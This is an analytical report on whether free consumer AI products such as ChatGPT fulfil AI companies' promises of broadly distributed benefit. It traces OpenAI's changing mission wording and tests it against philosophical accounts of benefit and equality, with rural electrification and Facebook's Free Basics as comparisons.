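# Whether free consumer access to AI counts as broadly distributed benefit

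## What AI companies have promised to distribute

Several companies that build artificial intelligence say their purpose is to benefit humanity as a whole, and they offer some of their products to the public for free. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, links the two most openly. It has said that it keeps ChatGPT free so that many people can take part in AI's opportunities. Whether the free product fulfills OpenAI's promise depends first on what the promise was, and the company has reworded it several times since 2015.

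In this report, a mission claim is a company's public statement that its purpose is to benefit humanity, or everyone. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, a status it usually loses within about a year. A free tier is the version of an AI product that costs the user no money, usually with limits or advertising. Free tiers don't always include a company's newest products. For example, the personal agents described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, come only with paid plans.

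Free AI products were very widely used by late 2026. OpenAI announced in July that it had passed a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By the end of September it reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in October that its Gemini app had 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). That is a monthly count, up 350 million from a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Adding the two totals would be misleading, because a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one and many people presumably use both apps.

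Most of these people pay nothing. ChatGPT had just over 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, which Faisal (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* was about one in twelve of its weekly users. That leaves roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT each week without a subscription. The number of paying subscribers has not necessarily doubled since February, when OpenAI reported 50 million, because the earlier figure left out business subscriptions.

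All of these are usage-based measures, which track who uses AI and how much. An income-based measure tracks who gains or loses money because of AI. A power-based measure describes who controls AI and who can act without the controller's permission. The three can vary independently. ChatGPT's user count would be the same if all the profit went to a thousand shareholders, or if a single executive could switch off every account.

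### From open research to "benefits", 2015 to 2018

OpenAI started as a nonprofit laboratory. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) set out to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, with no need to earn a financial return, and to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Its promise about distribution concerned AI itself, which should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI had no product to give away at this point, but it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

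The founders' reasons had a lot to do with power. Elon Musk, then co-chair with Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that "we want AI to be widespread" and that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in the same interview, which Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* quotes, of making AI freely available to everyone instead of leaving it with one very powerful entity. (Musk later sued OpenAI over its departure from the founding terms.)

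OpenAI has since dropped the word "safely" from its founding promise. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the sentence as ending "as is possible safely", and so does the copy of the press release that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends at "possible". The original wording let OpenAI hold back a dangerous model without breaking its promise, whereas now it would have to argue that "possible" already takes danger into account.

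By mid-2016 OpenAI was promising to distribute AI's benefits instead. In a June post on its technical goals, signed by Altman, Musk and two other founders, OpenAI (2016) gave its mission as building safe AI and ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". An early OpenAI mission page uses the same phrase about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or beat people at most kinds of work. The phrase also appears in the nonprofit's tax filing for 2016.

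The 2015 wording is about distributing AI and the 2016 wording is about distributing its benefits, so they set different tests for success. A company can distribute AI by giving people the software. Checking whether the benefits are spread evenly requires looking at what happens afterwards, because everyone might get the same software while most of the gain goes to people who already had capital or a good education. A laboratory could also keep its AI to itself, send everyone money, and arguably meet the 2016 wording but not the 2015 one.

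OpenAI's 2018 Charter lists principles for carrying out the company's mission, the first of which is "Broadly distributed benefits". Under that heading, OpenAI promised that if it gained a say in how AGI is deployed, it would try to have AGI "used for the benefit of all". It also promised not to help anyone use AI in ways that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty (the legal term for an obligation to put someone else's interests first) is to humanity, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

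The Charter drops the word "evenly" and keeps "broadly", which is weaker. It also adds a bar on concentrating power, and counting the users of free products can't show whether OpenAI is respecting it. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most people live on what they earn from such work, so a promise that these systems will benefit everyone is partly a promise about income, even though the Charter doesn't mention wages or ownership. The mission isn't tied to OpenAI's own products, because OpenAI would consider it fulfilled if its work helped others reach the same outcome.

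### The clause that dropped out of the tax filings

American nonprofits with tax-exempt status file a yearly return, Form 990, that includes a brief description of their mission. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions for the tax years 2016 to 2024 and traced the edits. He points out that the description carries some legal weight, since the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation is sticking to its mission.

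Every OpenAI filing from 2016 to 2023 includes the aim that benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", but the company changed other parts of the text. In 2018 it removed a sentence about building AI as part of a larger community and openly sharing plans and capabilities. In 2020 it shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity". In 2021 it replaced the aim of helping the world build safe AI with a statement that it would develop and deploy the technology itself. In 2022 it added the word "safely".

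OpenAI then cut nearly all of its mission statement. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, OpenAI used a single sentence to give its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

Commentators mostly noticed the loss of "safely". In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, the Fortune editor Gioino (2026) wrote that the word had been in every earlier filing, but the older texts printed in her article have "safe AI technology", and "safely" first appears in 2022. The distribution clause had been there from the start, but neither Gioino nor Willison remarked on its removal. Gioino quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, who argued that with no reference to safety in the mission, it will be hard to hold the boards accountable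 for safety. If he is right, it will also be hard to hold them accountable for even distribution.

OpenAI's answer, in a passage that Gioino also quotes, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This is partly right, since the Charter has had nearly the same short sentence since 2018, and OpenAI also spoke of building safe AGI and sharing the benefits with the world. But the two wordings don't mean the same thing. Suppose AI brings $100 to a village of ten people, and one of them gets $91 while the other nine get $1 each. AI has then benefited all of the village, but the benefits aren't evenly distributed. If "humanity" is read more loosely, as a total rather than each person in it, the nine wouldn't need to get anything.

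In its 2024 filing, OpenAI also presents a free product as a way to carry out its mission. It lists making o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, available for free among the year's accomplishments, and describes this as continuing a commitment to make AI's benefit "widely available and broadly beneficial". The nonprofit itself made about $7.6 million in grants that year, including some for AI safety research and "economic empowerment initiatives". It had earlier sponsored a study of basic income (regular cash payments with no work requirement), which is about the closest the filing comes to treating income as a form of benefit.

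### Use, prosperity and power in the 2026 statements

OpenAI's statements from 2026 are longer than the older ones and separate kinds of benefit that the older ones did not distinguish. *Our principles* (Altman, 26 April 2026) lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The first three correspond fairly well to power, use and income.

The empowerment principle is that people should be able to explore what AI can do, and that OpenAI should build products with which they can "reliably" accomplish "increasingly valuable tasks". On universal prosperity, Altman expects that giving everyone easy-to-use AI with plenty of computing power will improve everyone's quality of life, but he doesn't think this is enough for prosperity to be "fully realized and widely shared". He adds that governments may need to consider new economic models so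 that everyone can participate in the value created, and that the industry has to build a great deal of infrastructure to bring costs down.

Altman is more explicit still about democratization, which concerns power. He says OpenAI will resist AI's potential to consolidate power in the hands of the few, which means that key decisions about AI must be made through democratic processes, and not by AI laboratories alone, "in addition to giving everyone access to AI." By OpenAI's own account, then, universal access would not be enough to democratize AI.

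Altman isn't wholly consistent about this. He opens the same post by contrasting a future in which a few companies control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with one in which power is decentralised among people, and he says OpenAI wants as many people as possible to have "truly general AI". In that passage, access seems to be the way to spread power. Two paragraphs later, he treats it as only one part of what is needed. The second version seems more considered because he gives a reason for it, which is that someone still has to make the decisions about AI, however many people use it.

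Under adaptability, Altman also wrote that OpenAI can imagine periods when it would trade "some empowerment for more resilience", and he promised to be transparent about when and why the principles change. The commitment on use is therefore the one that OpenAI has openly said it might cut back for the sake of safety. The word lost from the 2015 text also concerned safety.

OpenAI (2026) made the plainest statement of the link between free access and shared benefit in its public policy agenda of 3 June 2026. It wrote that everyone should be able to participate in the new opportunities that AI creates, "and that's why we make ChatGPT available for free". As evidence of its commitment to accessible technology, the company said that it has as many women as men among its users, and more people earning under $100,000 than over it, "mirroring the broader global workforce". The income comparison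 is weak evidence because nearly all of the world's workers earn less than $100,000 a year. If 40% of users earned more than that, OpenAI's comparison would still hold, but the share of high earners would be many times larger than in the global workforce. OpenAI also favours work on tax changes, public wealth funds (state-owned investment funds that could pay out to citizens) and stronger safety nets, which would be unnecessary if free access were sufficient.

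Five days later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a plan, *Built for broad benefit* (2026). Its three goals were to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy while working to see the gains "widely shared", and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". The plan appeared alongside the news that OpenAI had filed for an initial public offering, a first sale of shares on the stock market (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026).

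The last of these is the most sweeping promise about use that OpenAI has made. It has no date and, despite the word "give", no price. Altman and Pachocki wrote of AI that is "abundant" and "affordable", but never said that the personal AGI would be free. They were more careful about income, writing that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates, which is less than promising everyone a share. They also committed to distributing the benefits of AI "as widely as possible", which is close to the 2016 formula, and the word "evenly" is again absent.

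They went further on power than OpenAI had before. They wrote that a good future can't be one where a few institutions control "most of the capability and most of the upside". They want power to be broadly distributed, and say this is why access matters, as do safety, privacy, affordability, open ecosystems and public oversight. Most of that list could be read as things that access doesn't provide.

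| OpenAI text | Use | Prosperity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding announcement, 2015, OpenAI | AI itself "broadly and evenly distributed" | Value for everyone rather than shareholders | AI as an extension of individual wills |
| Tax filings for 2016 to 2023, Willison | "Benefits", kind unspecified | "Benefits", kind unspecified | Nothing |
| Charter, 2018, OpenAI | AGI "used for the benefit of all" | Nothing specific | No uses that unduly concentrate power |
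| Mission in the filing for 2024, OpenAI | Unspecified | Unspecified | Nothing |
| Principles, April 2026, Altman | General AI for as many people as possible | An excellent life for everyone, perhaps with new economic models | Democratic decisions in addition to access |
| Policy agenda, June 2026, OpenAI | ChatGPT free of charge | Wealth funds, tax changes, safety nets | Repeats the principle on democratization |
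| Plan, June 2026, Altman and Pachocki | A personal AGI for everyone on Earth | An opportunity for a meaningful share | Broad distribution of power, public oversight |

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's main rivals have promised less about distribution, or have promised only one form of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its mission is to ensure that the world gets safely through the transition to transformative AI. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. That purpose includes no commitment about distribution, since humanity could benefit in the long term under almost any division of the gains.

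Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, similarly says it aims to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, without specifying who would receive which benefits. Google's corporate mission does include a promise of access, to make the world's information "universally accessible and useful", but it concerns information and long predates chatbots.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is the one that resembles OpenAI. In a July 2025 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company aimed to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, which is a promise to distribute use. He contrasted this with a vision he attributed to others in the industry, in which a central system does all the valuable work and people live on handouts from its output. He objected that individuals should direct the technology themselves. Meta therefore promises use and a certain kind of personal power but treats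 sharing out income as the thing to avoid, whereas Altman and Pachocki want people to have a chance at both.

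## The argument from free access to shared benefit

Altman set out OpenAI's case for access in a letter to employees in May 2025, when the company was changing its legal structure (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the company needed enough resources to "make our services broadly available to all of humanity", and that this was the best way to fulfil its mission. He said he could imagine few more direct ways to fulfil that mission than ChatGPT.

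He also said that access would lead to benefit because people would use AI for science, coding, health problems and learning, and would "create massive benefits for each other", so someone could benefit from AI without ever using it. He recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought that only a few trusted people should have AI, perhaps as an oracle that told scientists and presidents what to do. Compared with that, giving everyone the tool looks much more like benefiting humanity.

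Altman didn't promise free AI. He expected the plan to need hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly trillions, and OpenAI was already limiting use because it couldn't supply as much AI as people wanted. But a large part of the world's population can't afford a subscription, so OpenAI can reach "all of humanity" only with a product that is free or nearly free.

### Five premises

In its strongest form, the argument that free access fulfils the promise has five premises:

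1. Nearly everyone can get the product.
2. Those who can get it use it.
3. Using it leaves them better off.
4. AI doesn't cause them losses elsewhere that cancel the gain.
5. Gains of this size and spread are what the promise meant.

If all five premises are true, the company has kept its promise. But premises that are each true of "nearly" everyone can together leave out many people. Suppose that 90% of people can get the product, 90% of those use it, 90% of the users are better off for it, and 90% of those suffer no loss that cancels the gain. Each premise would sound true, but only about 66% of people would benefit overall, leaving out more than 2.5 billion.

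As Altman points out, people create benefits for each other, so a child whose nurse uses ChatGPT may gain without having an account. This supports the mission more than it supports the case for free consumer products, because the child would gain just as much if the nurse's hospital paid for the AI.

The premises need different evidence. To check who can get the product, a researcher needs the company's list of supported countries, its rules on age and identity, and data on who has a phone and a connection. Surveys and company logs can show whether people use it, as long as they count people and not accounts. Most of the world doesn't use ChatGPT in a given week, so by that measure premise 2 is false of most people, although weekly use is a demanding standard and the non-users include small children.

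Neither kind of count shows that use leaves people better off. Researchers can show this with experiments that give the product to people chosen at random and compare them with people who don't have it. Economists can also ask users what the product is worth to them. In OpenAI's *Making AI Work For Everyone*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson describes experiments in which researchers ask people how much they would need to be paid to stop using a free service for a while. The answers are evidence of benefit, but people can misjudge how a habit affects them.

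Premise 4 is the hardest to test, because people's losses may not come from their own use of the product. A translator might value a free chatbot at $200 a year and lose $10,000 a year in fees because her clients use one too. A survey of how much users value the chatbot would record only the $200. To measure the other effects, economists need data on wages, prices and ownership, plus a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without AI. No measurement can settle premise 5, because it concerns what a promise meant, which depends on the company's words and on what "benefit" and "broadly" mean.

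### What counts as a benefit

Here, a person benefits from AI if, counting all its effects on them, their life goes better than it would have gone without AI. Premise 3 compares only using the product with not using it, in a world where other people already use it. Suppose employers get used to the polished job applications that chatbots write. A job seeker is then better off with a free assistant than without one, and an experiment that took hers away would detect the loss. But she may still be no more likely to get a job than she was before chatbots existed.

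It is hard to say what makes a life go better. The philosopher John Rawls compared people's positions by their primary goods, things that "every rational man is presumed to want": rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. A free AI account isn't on his list, but it is similar because it is useful for almost any plan of life. If we judge benefit by goods alone, two people with the same account have received the same benefit.

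The economist Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected that Rawls's measure counts goods but not what goods do for people, and he saw an element of "fetishism" in this. His main example is a disabled person who has the same income as everyone else but can't get around as easily, and who isn't deprived of anything by Rawls's measure. Sen argued that such differences are widespread, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size. He proposed looking instead at basic capabilities: whether a person can move about, eat properly, find clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community.

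A conversion factor is anything that determines how far a person can turn a resource into a better life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) classifies these factors as personal, sociopolitical or environmental. Suppose two women have the same free chatbot. One reads well, has her own phone and lives near a hospital. The other reads with difficulty, borrows her husband's phone and lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor. Both describe a child's fever and learn correctly that the child needs a doctor that night, but only the first woman can get the child to one in time.

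Free AI may also help disadvantaged people more than others. An assistant that speaks and listens may do more for someone who can't read than for a graduate, and free legal advice is worth most to a person who could never have hired a lawyer. AI can therefore be a conversion factor itself, helping people get more from the schools, clinics and rights they already have. Whether it mostly narrows or widens gaps between people is an empirical question. Even some advocates of access think people need more than an account. Semafor's opinion piece *To get AI right, it should be a right* proposes a "Right to AI" that covers literacy as well as computing power and choice.

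Capabilities are opportunities, so someone can have one without using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with voting. A citizen who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport has the right to vote but no real opportunity to, while a citizen who lives nearby and stays at home had that opportunity. Turnout figures count both as non-voters. Chatbot user counts likewise don't distinguish people who tried AI and didn't want it from people who can't afford the mobile data. If many people tried AI and didn't want it, premise 2 is stricter than it needs to be.

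Asking people whether they are satisfied can miss what they need. Sen argued that a deprived person may be content because of a cheerful temperament or low expectations, and still be in need. Someone who has never had a good teacher, for example, may be delighted with a mediocre tutor.

Sen admitted that capabilities are hard to combine into one index and that their relative weights depend on the society. User accounts are far easier to count, but counting them wouldn't meet Rawls's standard either, because his list of primary goods includes income, wealth and opportunities. Rawls would measure what people have and Sen what they can do, and by either standard a free assistant is only one part of a person's position.

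### Four meanings of "broadly"

"Broadly" leaves open how many people must gain and how their gains should compare. At a minimum, nearly everyone alive should gain something they would notice, which rules out a benefit worth a cent a year. There are at least four more exact tests:

- **Everyone gains something.** Each person is better off than they would have been without AI.
- **Everyone has enough.** Each person ends up above some threshold for a decent life.
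- **The worst off gain most.** The biggest improvements go to the people who started with least.
- **Gains are roughly equal.** Each person's improvement is about the same size.

The table applies them to an imaginary world of three people. The scores represent how well each person's life goes, not money. As in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), one more unit counts as an equal benefit no matter who receives it. Before AI, the three people are at 10, 40 and 90, and 30 counts as enough.

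| Outcome | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Everyone gains | Everyone has enough | Worst off gain most | Roughly equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free assistant, profits to the richest | 12 | 45 | 120 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equal gains | 15 | 45 | 95 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Free assistant, plus transfers to the poorest | 32 | 45 | 85 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

No outcome can pass every test, because gains can't be both equal and largest for the worst off. The first outcome has the largest total gain, 37 units against 15 and 22, so it would be the best if benefit to "humanity" meant the sum of everyone's gains. It also satisfies a promise that everyone will benefit, but it leaves the poorest person at 12, well short of enough.

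Equal gains also don't make people equally well off. In the second row, the richest person is still 80 units ahead of the poorest. OpenAI's old aim of distributing benefits "evenly" was about gains, so a company could have met it in full without reducing existing inequality.

Rawls's own test is the difference principle. As Sen describes it, inequalities are acceptable only if they work out to everyone's advantage, with priority for the worst off. To pass, the company, or whoever defends the arrangement, has to show both that the poorest person has risen from 10 to 12 and that no workable alternative would have done more for that person. If the transfers in the third row are workable, the first row fails the test.

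Parfit distinguished caring about equality from giving priority to the worse off. On his Priority View, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", whether or not anyone else is better off. He compared this to altitude, since people high up a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

The Priority View leaves open how much extra weight the worse off should get, and the choice of weight can change which outcome ranks higher. Suppose a unit counts twice as much for the middle person as for the richest, and five times as much for the poorest. The first outcome then scores 50 and the second scores 40. If a unit counts ten times as much for the poorest instead, the first outcome scores 60 and the second, with equal gains, scores 65. The outcome with transfers scores higher than both at either weight, even though the richest person loses under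 it.

### The ten owners

Suppose a company gives all 8 billion people an AI assistant for free. Ten people own the company, receive all its profits, and make all its decisions, including who may use the assistant and what it will refuse to do. The assistant is worth $500 a year to each user, and the company makes $1 trillion a year in profit.

Together, the users receive $4 trillion, or 80% of the value the company creates. Each owner receives $100 billion, or 200 million times as much as each user. Both comparisons are accurate, though the company's defenders would presumably cite the users' 80% share and its critics the gap between each owner and each user.

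If the company promised only that everyone would gain something, it has kept that promise, but the gains are clearly not roughly equal. Whether everyone has enough depends partly on how much of the $500 is money and how much is the value of services such as advice, which can't be used to pay rent.

Now suppose a government taxes away the entire profit and divides it among all 8 billion people. Each gets $125 a year, a quarter of what the assistant was already worth to them. This suggests that a critic who cares only about the amounts should be less troubled by the owners' fortunes than they would be from the figure of 200 million alone. But the $125 is money, and it would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by more than a tenth.

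The source of the profit also matters. Suppose the company earned its $1 trillion by selling software that cut the pay of 100 million workers by $10,000 each. Even with an assistant worth $500, each of those workers is $9,500 worse off. Nearly 99% of people have still gained, so the company could claim to have kept a promise to benefit "nearly everyone", but not a promise to benefit everyone.

After the tax, the ten still make all the decisions. Some philosophers think this is the more important kind of inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egalitarianism distinguishes the idea that people should get the same from the idea that they should relate to one another as equals. Anderson defended the second idea in *What Is the Point of Equality?* She argued that academic writing on equality had become too absorbed in compensating people for bad luck, and that egalitarians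 should instead want a society in which nobody dominates anybody else. The ten owners would fail that standard even if they were kind, because everyone else has the assistant only as long as the owners allow it.

I think a provider's power to withdraw free access can make people worse off even if the provider never uses it. Many users would say so if their livelihoods depended on the assistant, because they would have to plan for losing it, and access that might be withdrawn is worth less than secure access. The reply that unused power hurts nobody is therefore too quick, even for someone who cares only about how well people's lives go.

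Parfit discusses a deeper objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that most goods already belong to particular people, so it makes no sense to ask how best to distribute them. On his view, if the ten owners acquired the company fairly, the users have no complaint. That is a serious position about justice in general, but it does little to defend a company that has publicly promised to benefit everyone, because a promise can give people a claim they didn't have before. OpenAI couldn't count the ten-owner world as a success, since its 2026 plan rules out such concentration.

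### Electricity on American farms

Altman and Pachocki open their 2026 plan with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. People there no longer had to haul water or wash clothes by hand, and their day no longer ended at sunset. Altman and Pachocki concede that many of the benefits "reached people unevenly", but argue that ordinary life changed as access spread.

The 1920s don't fit this story well. Private utilities wired most American cities in those years but left out most of the countryside, because a mile of rural line served only a few customers and the companies doubted that farmers would buy enough power to pay for it. By the mid-1930s about nine in ten city homes had electricity, compared with roughly one in ten farms.

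In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, and Congress passed a law to support it the following year. The agency made cheap long-term loans, mostly to cooperatives that farmers formed and owned themselves. It also financed household wiring and appliances, because a power line was of little use without them. By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had electricity. Some would have got it anyway as the economy recovered from the Depression, so the programme didn't cause the whole increase.

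The loans for power lines helped give people access to electricity, and the loans for wiring and appliances helped them turn that access into benefit. The cooperatives also let customers own their supplier and vote on how it was run, which no private utility had offered. If electricity is the model for AI, that model includes public money and shared ownership, which did much of what private supply had left undone.

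AI companies have an advantage over the old utilities because they can reach a remote village over existing phone networks, without building anything there. But each answer costs money, and a company still has to decide how much computing power to spend on people who pay nothing.

Electricity wasn't free either; households paid for what they used. Altman has predicted the same for AI. In a remark reported in Tom's Guide's *People will buy intelligence from us on a meter*, he described intelligence as a utility like electricity or water. A metered service can still benefit nearly everyone, as electricity eventually did in the United States, but it differs from free access.

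Altman and Pachocki cite a rise of about 23 years in average lifespan by the end of the 20th century and a rise of about 50% in average income, which they attribute partly to advances that electricity made possible. Both figures are averages, which can rise a lot even if the worst off gain nothing. A footnote in the same plan is more useful on this point because it contains a good argument against relying on access alone. Cars, they write, "only became broadly beneficial because societies built systems around them", such as seatbelts, traffic laws and roads.

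### Free Basics in India

Facebook's Free Basics is a closer match for a free AI product, since a technology company offered it at no charge and chose its limits. It let people use a set of internet services, including Facebook, without paying for mobile data. In late 2015, while India's telecoms regulator was consulting on whether to let operators charge different data prices for different websites, Zuckerberg made the case for Free Basics to the Indian public.

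Zuckerberg (2015), in *Free Basics protects net neutrality*, compared the service to a public library, which does a lot of good even though it doesn't hold every book. He reported that 15 million people had come online through the programme, in India and more than 30 other countries. He wrote that half of those who first went online with Free Basics were paying for the full internet within 30 days, and argued that it therefore led people to the wider internet rather than confining them to a limited set of services. He denied that it served Facebook's commercial interests, pointing out that its version of Facebook carried no advertisements. He also claimed that for every ten people who connect to the internet, roughly one escapes poverty.

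He gave no source for the poverty claim, and he described only one user, a farmer called Ganesh who looked up weather forecasts and crop prices. The figure of one half is better evidence, but it has no comparison group. Some of those people might have bought data that month anyway, and the other half hadn't started paying.

Opponents disputed the terms of the offer. The Conversation's *Facebook is no charity* describes access limited to Facebook, WhatsApp and a few selected sites, although Zuckerberg insisted that any developer could join. The campaign group Save The Internet, quoted in Fortune (2015), objected that Facebook and its partners would be free "while everything else remains paid". In an open letter to Zuckerberg, which appears in Governance Now's *Zuckerberg’s commitment fails to remove concerns over net neutrality*, the campaigners warned of a new divide between people with Facebook's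 selection and people with the open internet, and asked that any free scheme give users the whole internet. One of them, Nikhil Pahwa, noted that the Indian operator Aircel was already doing so, according to Global Voices' *Millions of Indians Slam Facebook's Free Basics App* (2015).

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) sided with the critics in February 2016. Its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* barred operators from varying the price of data according to its content, with fines of 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million, for violations. The rules don't name Free Basics, but *TRAI favors Net Neutrality, releases regulations against discriminatory tariffs* (Mandhani, 2016) called them a big blow to the service. Facebook withdrew it from India within three days, according to *There ain’t no such thing as free Internet*, a Harvard course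 post.

TRAI accepted that such schemes could bring people online. Mobile operators had also argued that other industries charge different prices for similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. Most Indians weren't yet online, and TRAI's main worry was that if their first internet was a selection made by a company, that selection alone would shape their "knowledge and outlook". TRAI also doubted that people who couldn't afford the internet would be able to move on to the paid version. It expected large, established websites to gain an advantage over small ones. It thought disclosure rules wouldn't help much, because people can't judge internet access properly until they have used it.

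TRAI's doubt that people would move on is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's figure, and the regulator's case was mostly a forecast, with no data of its own. But it didn't ban free access. Operators could still give away a limited amount of data as long as customers could use it anywhere on the internet, and they could cut prices for emergency services.

Much of the dispute was therefore about what to compare Free Basics with. It very probably benefited people like Ganesh compared with having no internet, but it looks worse compared with a small free allowance for the whole internet. Zuckerberg's strongest point was that banning Free Basics wouldn't create such an allowance, and that some people would lose the access they had. Later in 2016, the operator Jio launched with months of free data for the whole internet, and Indian data prices collapsed. That came from competition and a great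 deal of investment, so it doesn't prove TRAI's reasoning right, but it does show that a limited free service wasn't the only way to get poor people online.

Unlike Free Basics, a free chatbot doesn't make rival services more expensive by comparison. People can switch between several free assistants if they know about them. But TRAI's worry about users' outlook may apply more strongly to AI, because a chatbot writes the answers people read, while Free Basics chose which websites they could visit.

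### A mission to benefit everyone need not equalise

Defenders of free access can fairly say that much of this criticism holds companies to a standard they never accepted. A charity that hands out mosquito nets hasn't failed just because rich people still live longer than poor people. OpenAI's current mission is consistent with everyone gaining and some people gaining far more than others. Governments can deal with the inequality through taxes, and OpenAI's policy agenda suggests roughly this division of labour.

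They can draw some support from Parfit's Levelling Down Objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If a disaster destroyed everything that the better off have over the others, and helped nobody, inequality would disappear. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that this was in one way an improvement, which many people find absurd. Similarly, if the ten owners' profits vanished in a fire and no user gained a cent, the distribution would be more equal, but it is hard to see what would be good about it. The fortunes must be objectionable for some other reason, such as the good that the money could have done for other people or the power that it buys.

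This seems right, and it means a company can benefit humanity without benefiting everyone equally. But OpenAI should still be judged by its own promises. It promised even distribution for years, and it still promises to spread power widely. In the 2025 letter, Altman planned to spread the benefits through more than products. OpenAI's nonprofit would own a large share of the business and use the money so that AI "benefits everyone—not just a few".

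Relying on governments to reduce inequality is also harder across borders than within them. The United States can tax an American AI company's profits and spend the money on Americans. A user in Malawi gets the free assistant but none of the tax revenue, unless someone makes special arrangements. Parfit's Priority View applies equally to her, because it doesn't depend on which country a badly off person lives in.

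The reply also sets a low bar. Free web search and free email probably left most of their users better off too, and few people would say that the companies behind them had fulfilled a mission to humanity. If giving away a useful product is enough, OpenAI can keep its promise by doing little more than an ordinary business would. Keeping even this modest promise depends on premise 4. The translator who values her chatbot at $200 and has lost $10,000 in fees is worse off, and a mission to benefit everyone includes her even if it doesn't promise her equality with OpenAI's shareholders.

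## What a free account includes and who can open one

The argument from free access assumes that nearly everyone can get the product, but whether they can depends on which version of ChatGPT one means. In late 2026, free users had unlimited text chats with the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, while the company's best public model required a plan costing at least $20 a month. By a rough count, only about half of the world's people could open an account.

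### Levels of access

The table lists seven levels of access, with ChatGPT's US prices.

| Level | Monthly price | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| No account | Nothing | Basic chat, without saved conversations |
| Free | Nothing | GPT-6 Luna, unlimited everyday text chats, some files, images and voice, ads in some countries |
| Go | $8 | The same model with higher limits, ads in some countries |
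| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol for chat, GPT-6.2 Astra for office work and coding, personal agents, no ads |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Astra for the hardest questions, much higher limits, no ads |
| Vetted organisations | Varies | Specialised or dangerous models |
| Laboratory staff | Not for sale | Unreleased models |

Astra, Sol and Luna are versions of the same family, from the most capable to the cheapest. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats on 7 October 2026. Plus subscribers got Sol, and Free and Go users started getting Luna a day later. The *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model, but it is probably out of date, because the release notes give a date for the change.

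The prices OpenAI charges developers give some idea of the gap. Companies bill AI use in tokens, which are small units of text. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Rolls Out Cheaper GPT-6 Sol & Luna Models* reports that GPT-6 Luna starts at $0.10 per million input tokens and GPT-6 Sol costs $2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. Astra costs $8, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), which is 80 times the price of Luna, the free users' model.

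Luna isn't 80 times worse, and even companies that can afford the best models often choose cheaper ones. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, used data from Ramp, a spending-management platform for American businesses. Frontier models' share of AI use on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said companies were steering employees towards mid-tier models because those are also very good. But the models he named, Terra and Sonnet, are a step above the small model that free users get.

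### What stayed limited

OpenAI stopped limiting free users' text chats in August 2026 and also gave them a "Think" button for harder questions. It said that both would be subject only to safeguards against abuse.

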